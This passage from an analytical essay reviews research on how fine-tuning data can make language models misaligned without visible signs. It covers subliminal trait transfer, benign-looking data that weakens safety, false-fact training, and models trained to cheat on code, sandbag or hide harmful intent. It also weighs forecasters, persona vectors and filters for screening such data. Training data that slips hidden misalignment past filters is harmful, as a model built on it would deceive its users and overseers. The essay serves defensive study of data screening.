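- *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) used benign examples that nevertheless weaken a model's safety. In a file of 1,000, small shares of them had small or unstable effects. Larger shares had stronger effects, which ordinary examples only partly reversed.
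- *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found no benefit from dilution. Training on synthetic documents mixed half and half with ordinary text had raised a model's misalignment score. Reducing the documents to 1% of the mixture, from about 56,000 to 1,500, raised the score slightly further.

A developer can therefore expect ordinary data to help on ordinary questions in many cases, but can't calculate how much is enough.

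In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to explain why some behaviour spreads and some stays in one context. They propose that a model has a default persona, which appears when it has no special instructions, and local personas, which particular instructions bring out. In their account, training under instructions close to the default changes the default persona, and the new behaviour spreads because that persona influences all the others. Training under more unusual instructions mainly changes a local persona.

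To test this, the researchers fine-tuned 120 models, using two base models, four behaviours and 15 sets of instructions. One behaviour, mentioning goblins, came from a real case. OpenAI had rewarded a "nerdy" persona for metaphors about creatures, and its chatbot began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations.

Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each set of instructions moved the model's internal activity from its default state. After training, they measured how narrow the trained behaviour was by subtracting its average rate under other instructions from its rate under the training instructions. Among sets of instructions for the same behaviour, those that moved the activity further tended to produce narrower effects, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

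They also tested something close to dilution. They trained models to mention goblins or to cheat on coding tasks under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", and in some runs they mixed the original model's ordinary answers into the training data.

| Model and behaviour | Ordinary answers added? | Rate under the training instruction | Average rate under other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
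| Qwen3-4B, goblins | no | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | yes | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, cheating | no | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, cheating | yes | 85.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | no | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | yes | 64.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cheating | no | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cheating | yes | 86.7% | 25.0% |

The ordinary answers removed most of the behaviour in other contexts but almost none of it under the training instruction, where it became more common in three of the four comparisons. This matches the results for the Hitler persona and the insecure code. These results suggest keeping separate odds for each context, with the default persona linking them.

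The evidence is limited because both models are small and every context in the study was a fixed instruction at the start of a conversation. The researchers leave open whether their results extend to contexts that build up over several messages or come from a document. They also warn that the distance only helps to rank sets of instructions by how narrow the trained behaviour will be, not to predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

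### Deleting a model and recalling a fact

A government can't take back a secret once outsiders know it. It can sometimes make the secret useless by changing a code or moving a ship, but a patient whose date of birth has been disclosed can't change it. The Census Bureau can publish less in 2030, but anyone with copies of the 2010 tables will keep them.

A developer can test a fine-tuned model before anyone outside the company uses it, and can delete it and go back to the base model if it turns out badly. A mistake in reviewing the fine-tuning data therefore doesn't have to cause any harm, which is probably the developer's greatest advantage over a classification officer.

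Deleting a fine-tuned model is less effective after its release. Deletion can't undo bad advice that people have already followed, and anyone who has downloaded the model's weights can keep using it. The model's answers may also have spread. Feng and colleagues note that language models increasingly write and filter other models' training data and judge those models' outputs. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes ten thousand answers for another project before its developer deletes it. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a model from the same family trained on those answers could pick up the deleted model's traits, even if each answer is harmless.

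Further training is a less certain way to remove misalignment than deleting the model. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 benign examples, but 0.1% of answers to ordinary questions were still misaligned, as were 0.41% with the coding instructions, compared with zero for a model that had never been trained on the insecure code. The remaining risk is small, but a developer who still has the base model can avoid it by deleting the fine-tuned model and starting again.

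### One fine-tune after another

Fine-tuning is most like disclosure when someone trains the same model repeatedly, starting each round from the previous result. By each new round, earlier training files have already changed the model, much as readers of a new release remember earlier releases.

Zhao and colleagues tested this in two stages. They first taught a model to mention goblins without any special instructions, then trained it under particular instructions to be sycophantic by praising users' solutions. The first stage made the sycophancy spread more widely, even though it had nothing to do with goblins. Sycophancy was 7.4 percentage points more common under the instructions used in training than under others, compared with 20.7 points when the first stage was skipped.

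The first stage doesn't need to teach any new behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers used 8,000 passages of ordinary web text to train a model to respond the same way with "playful mentor" instructions as without them. They then trained it to cheat on coding tasks under those same instructions. The gap in cheating between the training instructions and other instructions fell from 18.5 points to roughly zero. A reviewer of the first file would have found only ordinary text. The effect of a file can therefore depend on an earlier file that nobody would reject, although this isn't a true mosaic of harmless parts, because the second file openly taught cheating.

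Repetition alone can also cause harm to build up. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models that trained on their own answers over several rounds. The researchers varied how many of the 20 prompts were harmful requests. Even with 5 harmful prompts, the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests in all but one of the tests.

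Differential privacy's composition rules bound the total privacy loss from several releases, but no such rule exists for the combined effect of a series of fine-tunes. The order of the fine-tunes matters, and a later round can strengthen or reverse an earlier one.

The provider of a fine-tuning service can check how a new file combines with earlier ones, which the two hospitals whose 3-anonymous tables together exposed a patient could not do. The provider has the current model, which already reflects every earlier round of fine-tuning. A trial fine-tune of that model on the new file therefore tests the combined effect of all the files, even if the provider has deleted the old ones. A trial on the original base model would test only the new file.

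### Approval of the parts

A defender of the comparison can accept all these differences, because the comparison's central claim is only that approving every part doesn't settle whether the whole is acceptable. This is true of shipping records, hospital data and the 90 biographical answers, even though the records and hospital data inform a reader and the answers change a model.

This is a good reply, but the claim is true of many other things. Two medicines can each be safe alone and dangerous together, yet classification law wouldn't help anyone prescribe them. The comparison is still useful because in classification, privacy and fine-tuning alike, the result depends heavily on what the combiner already knows. Even this similarity is weaker in subliminal learning. A student model picks up its teacher's preference for owls most easily when both models started with the same internal numbers,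 and those numbers aren't knowledge in any ordinary sense.

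## Can a reviewer who reads the whole set see the pattern?

Classification law and privacy research both assume that someone who has all the pieces of information can see what they reveal together. This is true almost by definition, because a set of documents reveals nothing if no reader can learn anything from it. But a training set's effect on a model doesn't depend on what a reader can learn from it, so the set can change the model in ways that nobody could have predicted from the examples. In those cases, reading the whole file helps a reviewer no more than reading each row separately.

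The comparison therefore depends on how often someone can find the pattern before training. In some training sets, a reader can name the pattern. In others, readers miss it, but measurements made with a language model detect it. In the rest, neither readers nor these measurements detect it until someone trains a model.

### Patterns a reader can name

A reviewer who read all 90 biographical facts about Hitler could see the pattern. The pattern in the slanted economics answers of Graham and colleagues is also visible, at least to a reader who knows some economics. The same researchers also trained models on 100 conversational answers about music. One version of the answers preferred country music, and the other preferred pop, indie and hip-hop. Neither version mentioned parties, politicians or policies, but six independent judges who relabelled the material blind confirmed which was coded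 right and which left.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because judges who sort answers into left and right already know that the pattern is political. A reviewer of a customer's file doesn't have that hint, and would have to notice country music among everything else the answers have in common. A fairer test would mix slanted files with ordinary ones and ask reviewers what, if anything, was odd about each. Nobody appears to have run that test with human reviewers, but researchers have run a version of it with language models.

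### A forecaster that reads the file

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 5,000 questions about the effects of fine-tuning. A typical question is whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will make it more deceptive. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. To get the answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions on each kind of failure. They counted an increase in failures only if it was statistically significant and larger than the change caused in the same model by harmless training, such as training on geography.

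The forecaster starts with an AI auditor that can search all 1,000 examples in a dataset and usually reads 100 to 200 of them. The auditor writes a short report on any corrupting patterns and how common they are. A language model then scores how coherently those patterns push towards each failure, and the highest score is used as a measure of how broadly the data corrupts. A simple statistical formula combines the scores with how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model chose the bad answer before fine-tuning.

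The researchers tested the forecaster on nine datasets and five models it had not seen, all stronger than the models it had learned from. Its AUROC was 0.801, meaning that when given one case where the failure appeared and one where it didn't, it rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Leading language models that read 100 examples and estimated a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

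Much of the 0.801 doesn't come from reading the data. A version using only which failures are common and how the model behaved beforehand scored 0.736. Reading helped more with a reviewer's actual task, comparing datasets for the same failure, where it raised the score from 0.70 to 0.80. But it did not help the forecaster predict which failures a given dataset would cause in which models. The researchers describe the forecaster as mostly estimating how hazardous the dataset is, with a weak correction for the model. This is a serious gap because the same file can have very different effects on different models.

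The benchmark also makes the reader's task easier. In ten of the datasets, every example shows a failure, such as a financial prediction stated with false confidence. The researchers kept an example only if one AI check confirmed the failure and another judged that a safety reviewer would let it through. A reader who knew what to look for could therefore find the problem in a single row. The biographical facts would be a harder test, because none of them contains a failure.

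### Filtering with a forecast

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean data. In each round, the forecaster predicts which failures the file will cause, and a classifier deletes the rows that show any of them. The classifier receives the forecast and the reasons for it along with each row.

The first test used 1,000 examples. Half were harmless, a quarter were flattering business advice, and a quarter were coding help that was deliberately worse than it could have been, which researchers call sandbagging. Without the forecast, the classifier caught 2% of the sandbagging rows, presumably because a single shallow answer just looks lazy. With the forecast, it caught 21%. It caught 9% with a more neutral prompt and no forecast, so wording explains part of the gain. Information about the whole set does seem to help the classifier judge a part of it, but even with the forecast it missed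 nearly four-fifths of the sandbagging rows.

The researchers then filtered 1,000 real conversations from the public collection UltraChat, which had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. The forecast-based method removed 244 rows and an ordinary classifier removed 109. As a control, the researchers removed half the rows at random. On the multiple-choice questions, the forecast-based method left the least added misalignment in three of the four models compared, and tied with the ordinary classifier in the fourth.

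Removing half the file is not a fair control, because it deletes twice as much data. For a closer comparison, the researchers removed 244 rows at random. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers, in percentage points:

| Model | No filtering | 244 rows removed using forecasts | 244 rows removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
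| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

For GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better than careful deletion, and a second forecast-based selection gave the same result. The researchers have no tested explanation. A fourth model, Qwen3.6-27B, hardly changed under any method.

The benefit was also unclear in open conversation. An AI auditor held conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1, each trained on one of the files, and a judge scored how concerning the model's behaviour was from 1 to 10. Scores were higher than the original GPT-4.1's by 0.09 with forecast-based filtering, 0.12 with ordinary filtering, 0.13 with no filtering, and 0.21 when half the rows were removed at random. The error bars for forecast-based filtering and no filtering overlap.

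Those error bars are also too narrow, because they treat 1,500 conversations about 15 failures as independent. With a correction for this, they are about three times as wide, and none of the four versions clearly differs from the original model. Forecast-based filtering still beats removing half the rows, but it does not beat leaving the file unchanged.

UltraChat may contain too little harm for filtering to matter. When the researchers planted 100 flattering answers among 900 ordinary conversations, forecast-based filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another. The method seems to help most when the file contains a pattern a reader could name.

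### Patterns that only instruments detect

The simplest tools measure only the training text, without examining the model. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and tried to get harmful answers from each version with three automated attacks. The attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time against the original model. Training on engineering data raised this to 20.0%, legal or cybersecurity data to 21.7%, and two deliberately harmful datasets to 42.5% and 61.7%. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the training answers were longer, more toxic and less varied in vocabulary, with correlations of about 0.7 in absolute value.

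This is weak evidence for screening by text features. The rise after legal training is about seven extra successes in 240 attempts. The correlations probably reflect little more than the difference between the two harmful datasets and the other four. Their reported significance is consistent with treating 18 data points as independent, presumably three attacks on each of six models. With only six datasets, a correlation that strong would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The researchers leave to future work whether such features can predict a model's vulnerability before training.

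A better method uses a language model's probabilities. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told an assistant that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The assistant then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Filters removed any answer that seemed harmful or unusual. Amram then used a related model that had only been pretrained to measure the probability of each answer under two descriptions of the assistant, one secretly harmful and one neutral. The score sums the logarithms of the ratios of these probabilities, as in the odds calculation for personas.

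With 30 answers, the score ranked the secretly harmful assistant above an ordinary one 94% of the time. When GPT-4.1 was shown the same answers and asked which assistant wrote them, it was correct 48% of the time. The model that had written the answers was correct 36% of the time.

The method works because faint evidence accumulates. Amram also compared lists of numbers from a model told to love owls with lists from a model told to love trains. The score ranked one list correctly 62% of the time and a batch of 30 correctly 96% of the time. Basic statistics predicts nearly the same improvement. If the lists are independent and their scores follow a bell curve, the expected rate for 30 is

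Φ(√30 × Φ⁻¹(0.62)) ≈ Φ(5.48 × 0.305) ≈ 95%

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit and Φ reverses it. A reviewer with this instrument could learn very little from any one list and a great deal from thirty.

But the reviewer must already suspect owls, and the signal is uneven. The score ranked owl lists above lists written without a special instruction only 70% of the time, and it could not distinguish secretly harmful assistants from secretly friendly ones by their number lists. Amram's main tests identify the instruction behind the answers, not what a model will do after training on them.

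### Persona vectors

Other instruments measure a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. To find the persona vector for dishonesty, researchers have the model answer questions under instructions to be dishonest, then under instructions to be honest. They average the activations in each case and subtract the honest average from the dishonest one. The difference is a direction, and the further activations lie along it, the more they resemble those the model produces when it plays a dishonest character.

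Researchers calculate a training example's reading by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the vector and adding the results. If the vector had only two numbers instead of thousands, say (0.6, 0.8), an answer with activations (3, 1) would have a reading of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

The reading means more when compared with the reading for the model's own answer to the same question. If that answer has activations (2, 0), its reading is 1.2, so the training example is 1.4 further in the dishonest direction. The model learns little from an example that matches what it would have written anyway. But Kowal and colleagues found that generating the model's answers took about two and a half times as long as scoring the examples without the comparison.

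A reviewer who uses persona vectors has to choose the traits in advance. *From Data to Behavior* avoids this by averaging the activations of the whole training set and adding a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. The researchers tried this on sets that make models favour a particular animal, leader or place, after removing every visible sign of the preference. A keyword search and GPT-4o found nothing in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite:

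| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two predictions are close. The one for Reagan has the right direction but is far too small, and the one for New York is badly wrong. The researchers tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result, but a reviewer could not tell which multiple was best before training. A reviewer would also have to know which questions to ask, since nothing in the average itself points to pandas.

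### The same false facts with different results

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that training sets differed in a way that readers and instruments largely failed to detect. They taught Qwen3.6-27B false versions of 12 facts, for example that Britain voted to remain in the European Union in 2016 and never left. They made two false sets for each fact, and a truthful one for comparison.

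For the "instructed" set, the researchers told a model to rely on the false claim in its answers and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive" set, they described a world in which the claim was true, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this. They deleted these instructions before training, so both files contained only questions and answers, including ordinary requests such as planning a weekend in Paris for someone who lives in London.

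Models trained on either set stated the false fact, but the instructed set caused more misalignment for all 12 facts on one collection of unrelated test questions. On another collection, it caused more for 11 facts and the same amount for one. The gap was widest for facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and was nearly zero for some others.

The researchers propose that a model becomes misaligned when it asserts something it doesn't believe. After training, they used a probe, a simple program that reads a model's activations, to measure how far the model still represented the true fact as truer than the false one. Among models trained on the instructed sets, those that held on to the true fact more strongly were more misaligned, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two collections of test questions. The immersive sets gave the model a coherent story, so it usually came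 to believe the false fact. The explanation is plausible, but a correlation across 12 facts doesn't prove that disbelief causes the misalignment.

Content filters did not distinguish between the two kinds of set, which the researchers checked for seven of the facts. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false set, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.25%. Both filters flagged more than three-quarters of the answers in sets of openly bad medical or financial advice.

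The two kinds of set differ in wording. A classifier that only counts words told them apart 89% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 60% on a fact it had not seen, where guessing would give 50%. It had mostly learned how each topic was phrased, so it offered no general warning sign.

The persona-vector readings were more informative, but mostly about whether the data was false. The researchers measured eight traits using the model as it was before fine-tuning. Both false sets scored higher than the truthful sets on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, and by similar amounts. This makes sense, because the model already represents both sets' claims as false before fine-tuning. The two false sets differ in whether the model comes to believe their claims. That happens during fine-tuning, so a reading taken beforehand may not predict the misalignment.

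The researchers' summary that persona vectors "cannot tell the two framings apart" is slightly too strong. The instructed sets scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. But a reviewer would have had no reason to watch that trait, and scores for the more obvious choice, "evil", were higher in the less harmful set for three of the facts. The researchers suspect that the sycophancy scores reflect the instruction never to qualify the claim, in which case the difference might not appear in data written another way.

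A fixed threshold would work poorly too. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on increasingly wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. Within each subject, more incorrect data had higher dishonesty readings. But across all four subjects, the dishonesty readings had almost no correlation with the resulting misalignment (0.05), while readings for machiavellianism correlated much more strongly (0.78).

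A reviewer could reject both kinds of false set because the facts are wrong. But that check doesn't help a company that wants to teach its model about a new law or election result. If the update contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, the model may not distinguish it from a falsehood like the story about Britain. The study didn't test events from after the model's training data ended, so it is unclear how often true updates cause the same harm.

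Subliminal learning can be even harder to detect, because the examples may be only numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover a hidden preference without knowing in advance what it is, but this requires fine-tuning a model on several sets from the same teacher and looking for the change that all the sets produce.

It is hard to show that no method could detect a pattern before training. Two filters and eight traits are a small sample of what could be tested, and the owl lists also looked meaningless until someone found the right measurement. Reviewers will probably become able to screen some sets that nobody can screen today, but they can't count on that when deciding whether to train on one now.

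### Ten harmful sets among ten thousand

Even a good screen has trouble when harmful sets are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 training sets, of which 10 are harmful. Its screen catches 90% of the harmful sets and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- harmful sets flagged: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- harmless sets flagged: 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

Only 9 of the 509 flagged sets are harmful. If the company rejected them all, it would turn away 500 innocent customers to stop 9 harmful sets, much as agencies have withheld harmless records based on overbroad mosaic claims.

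Benchmarks can hide this problem when failures are more common in them than in practice. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the failure appeared in about 22% of cases. If 22% of the company's sets were harmful, about 84% of the sets flagged by the same screen would be harmful. When only one set in a thousand is harmful, that share falls below 2%.

The imaginary screen is also much better than the published forecaster, which has an AUROC of 0.801. If we treat the forecaster's forecasts as verdicts on whole sets, and assume its scores for harmful and harmless sets follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 3 of the 10 harmful sets while flagging 5% of the harmless ones. To catch 9, it would have to flag more than 5,000 harmless sets.

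A second stage of review must therefore clear nearly all of the 500 harmless sets while keeping the 9 harmful ones. If it clears 99% of the harmless sets and keeps 8 of the harmful ones, 13 sets remain, and people can examine each one closely. If it clears only 90%, about 50 harmless sets remain, and most rejections would still be mistakes.

The second stage also needs a different kind of evidence, because another program that reads the text would probably make many of the same mistakes as the first. Trial fine-tuning is a better choice because it measures what the model does after training. At 42 minutes per run, as in *From Data to Behavior*, 509 trials would take about 15 days on one processor, and trials of all 10,000 sets would take more than nine months. Testing the trained models would take additional time in both cases.

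The screen can suggest what to test in these trials. If it predicts flattery, reviewers can start there, then use the lines fitted by Mukherjee and colleagues to estimate how far the flattery will spread. They should test for other failures too, because a flagged file may be harmful in a different way than the screen predicted. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes how to take persona-vector readings at every saved checkpoint, which could show a model drifting before its answers change. For files that teach new facts, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest checking whether the model believes the facts as well as whether it can repeat them.

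A second stage can't catch the harmful set that the screen missed, because that set never reaches it. The company could also run trials on some of the 9,491 sets that the screen passed, but a random sample of 500 would include the missed one only about 5% of the time. Over many months, such samples would show roughly how often the screen misses a harmful set. They would rarely catch a particular one, so the company would still need to watch how its models behave after release.
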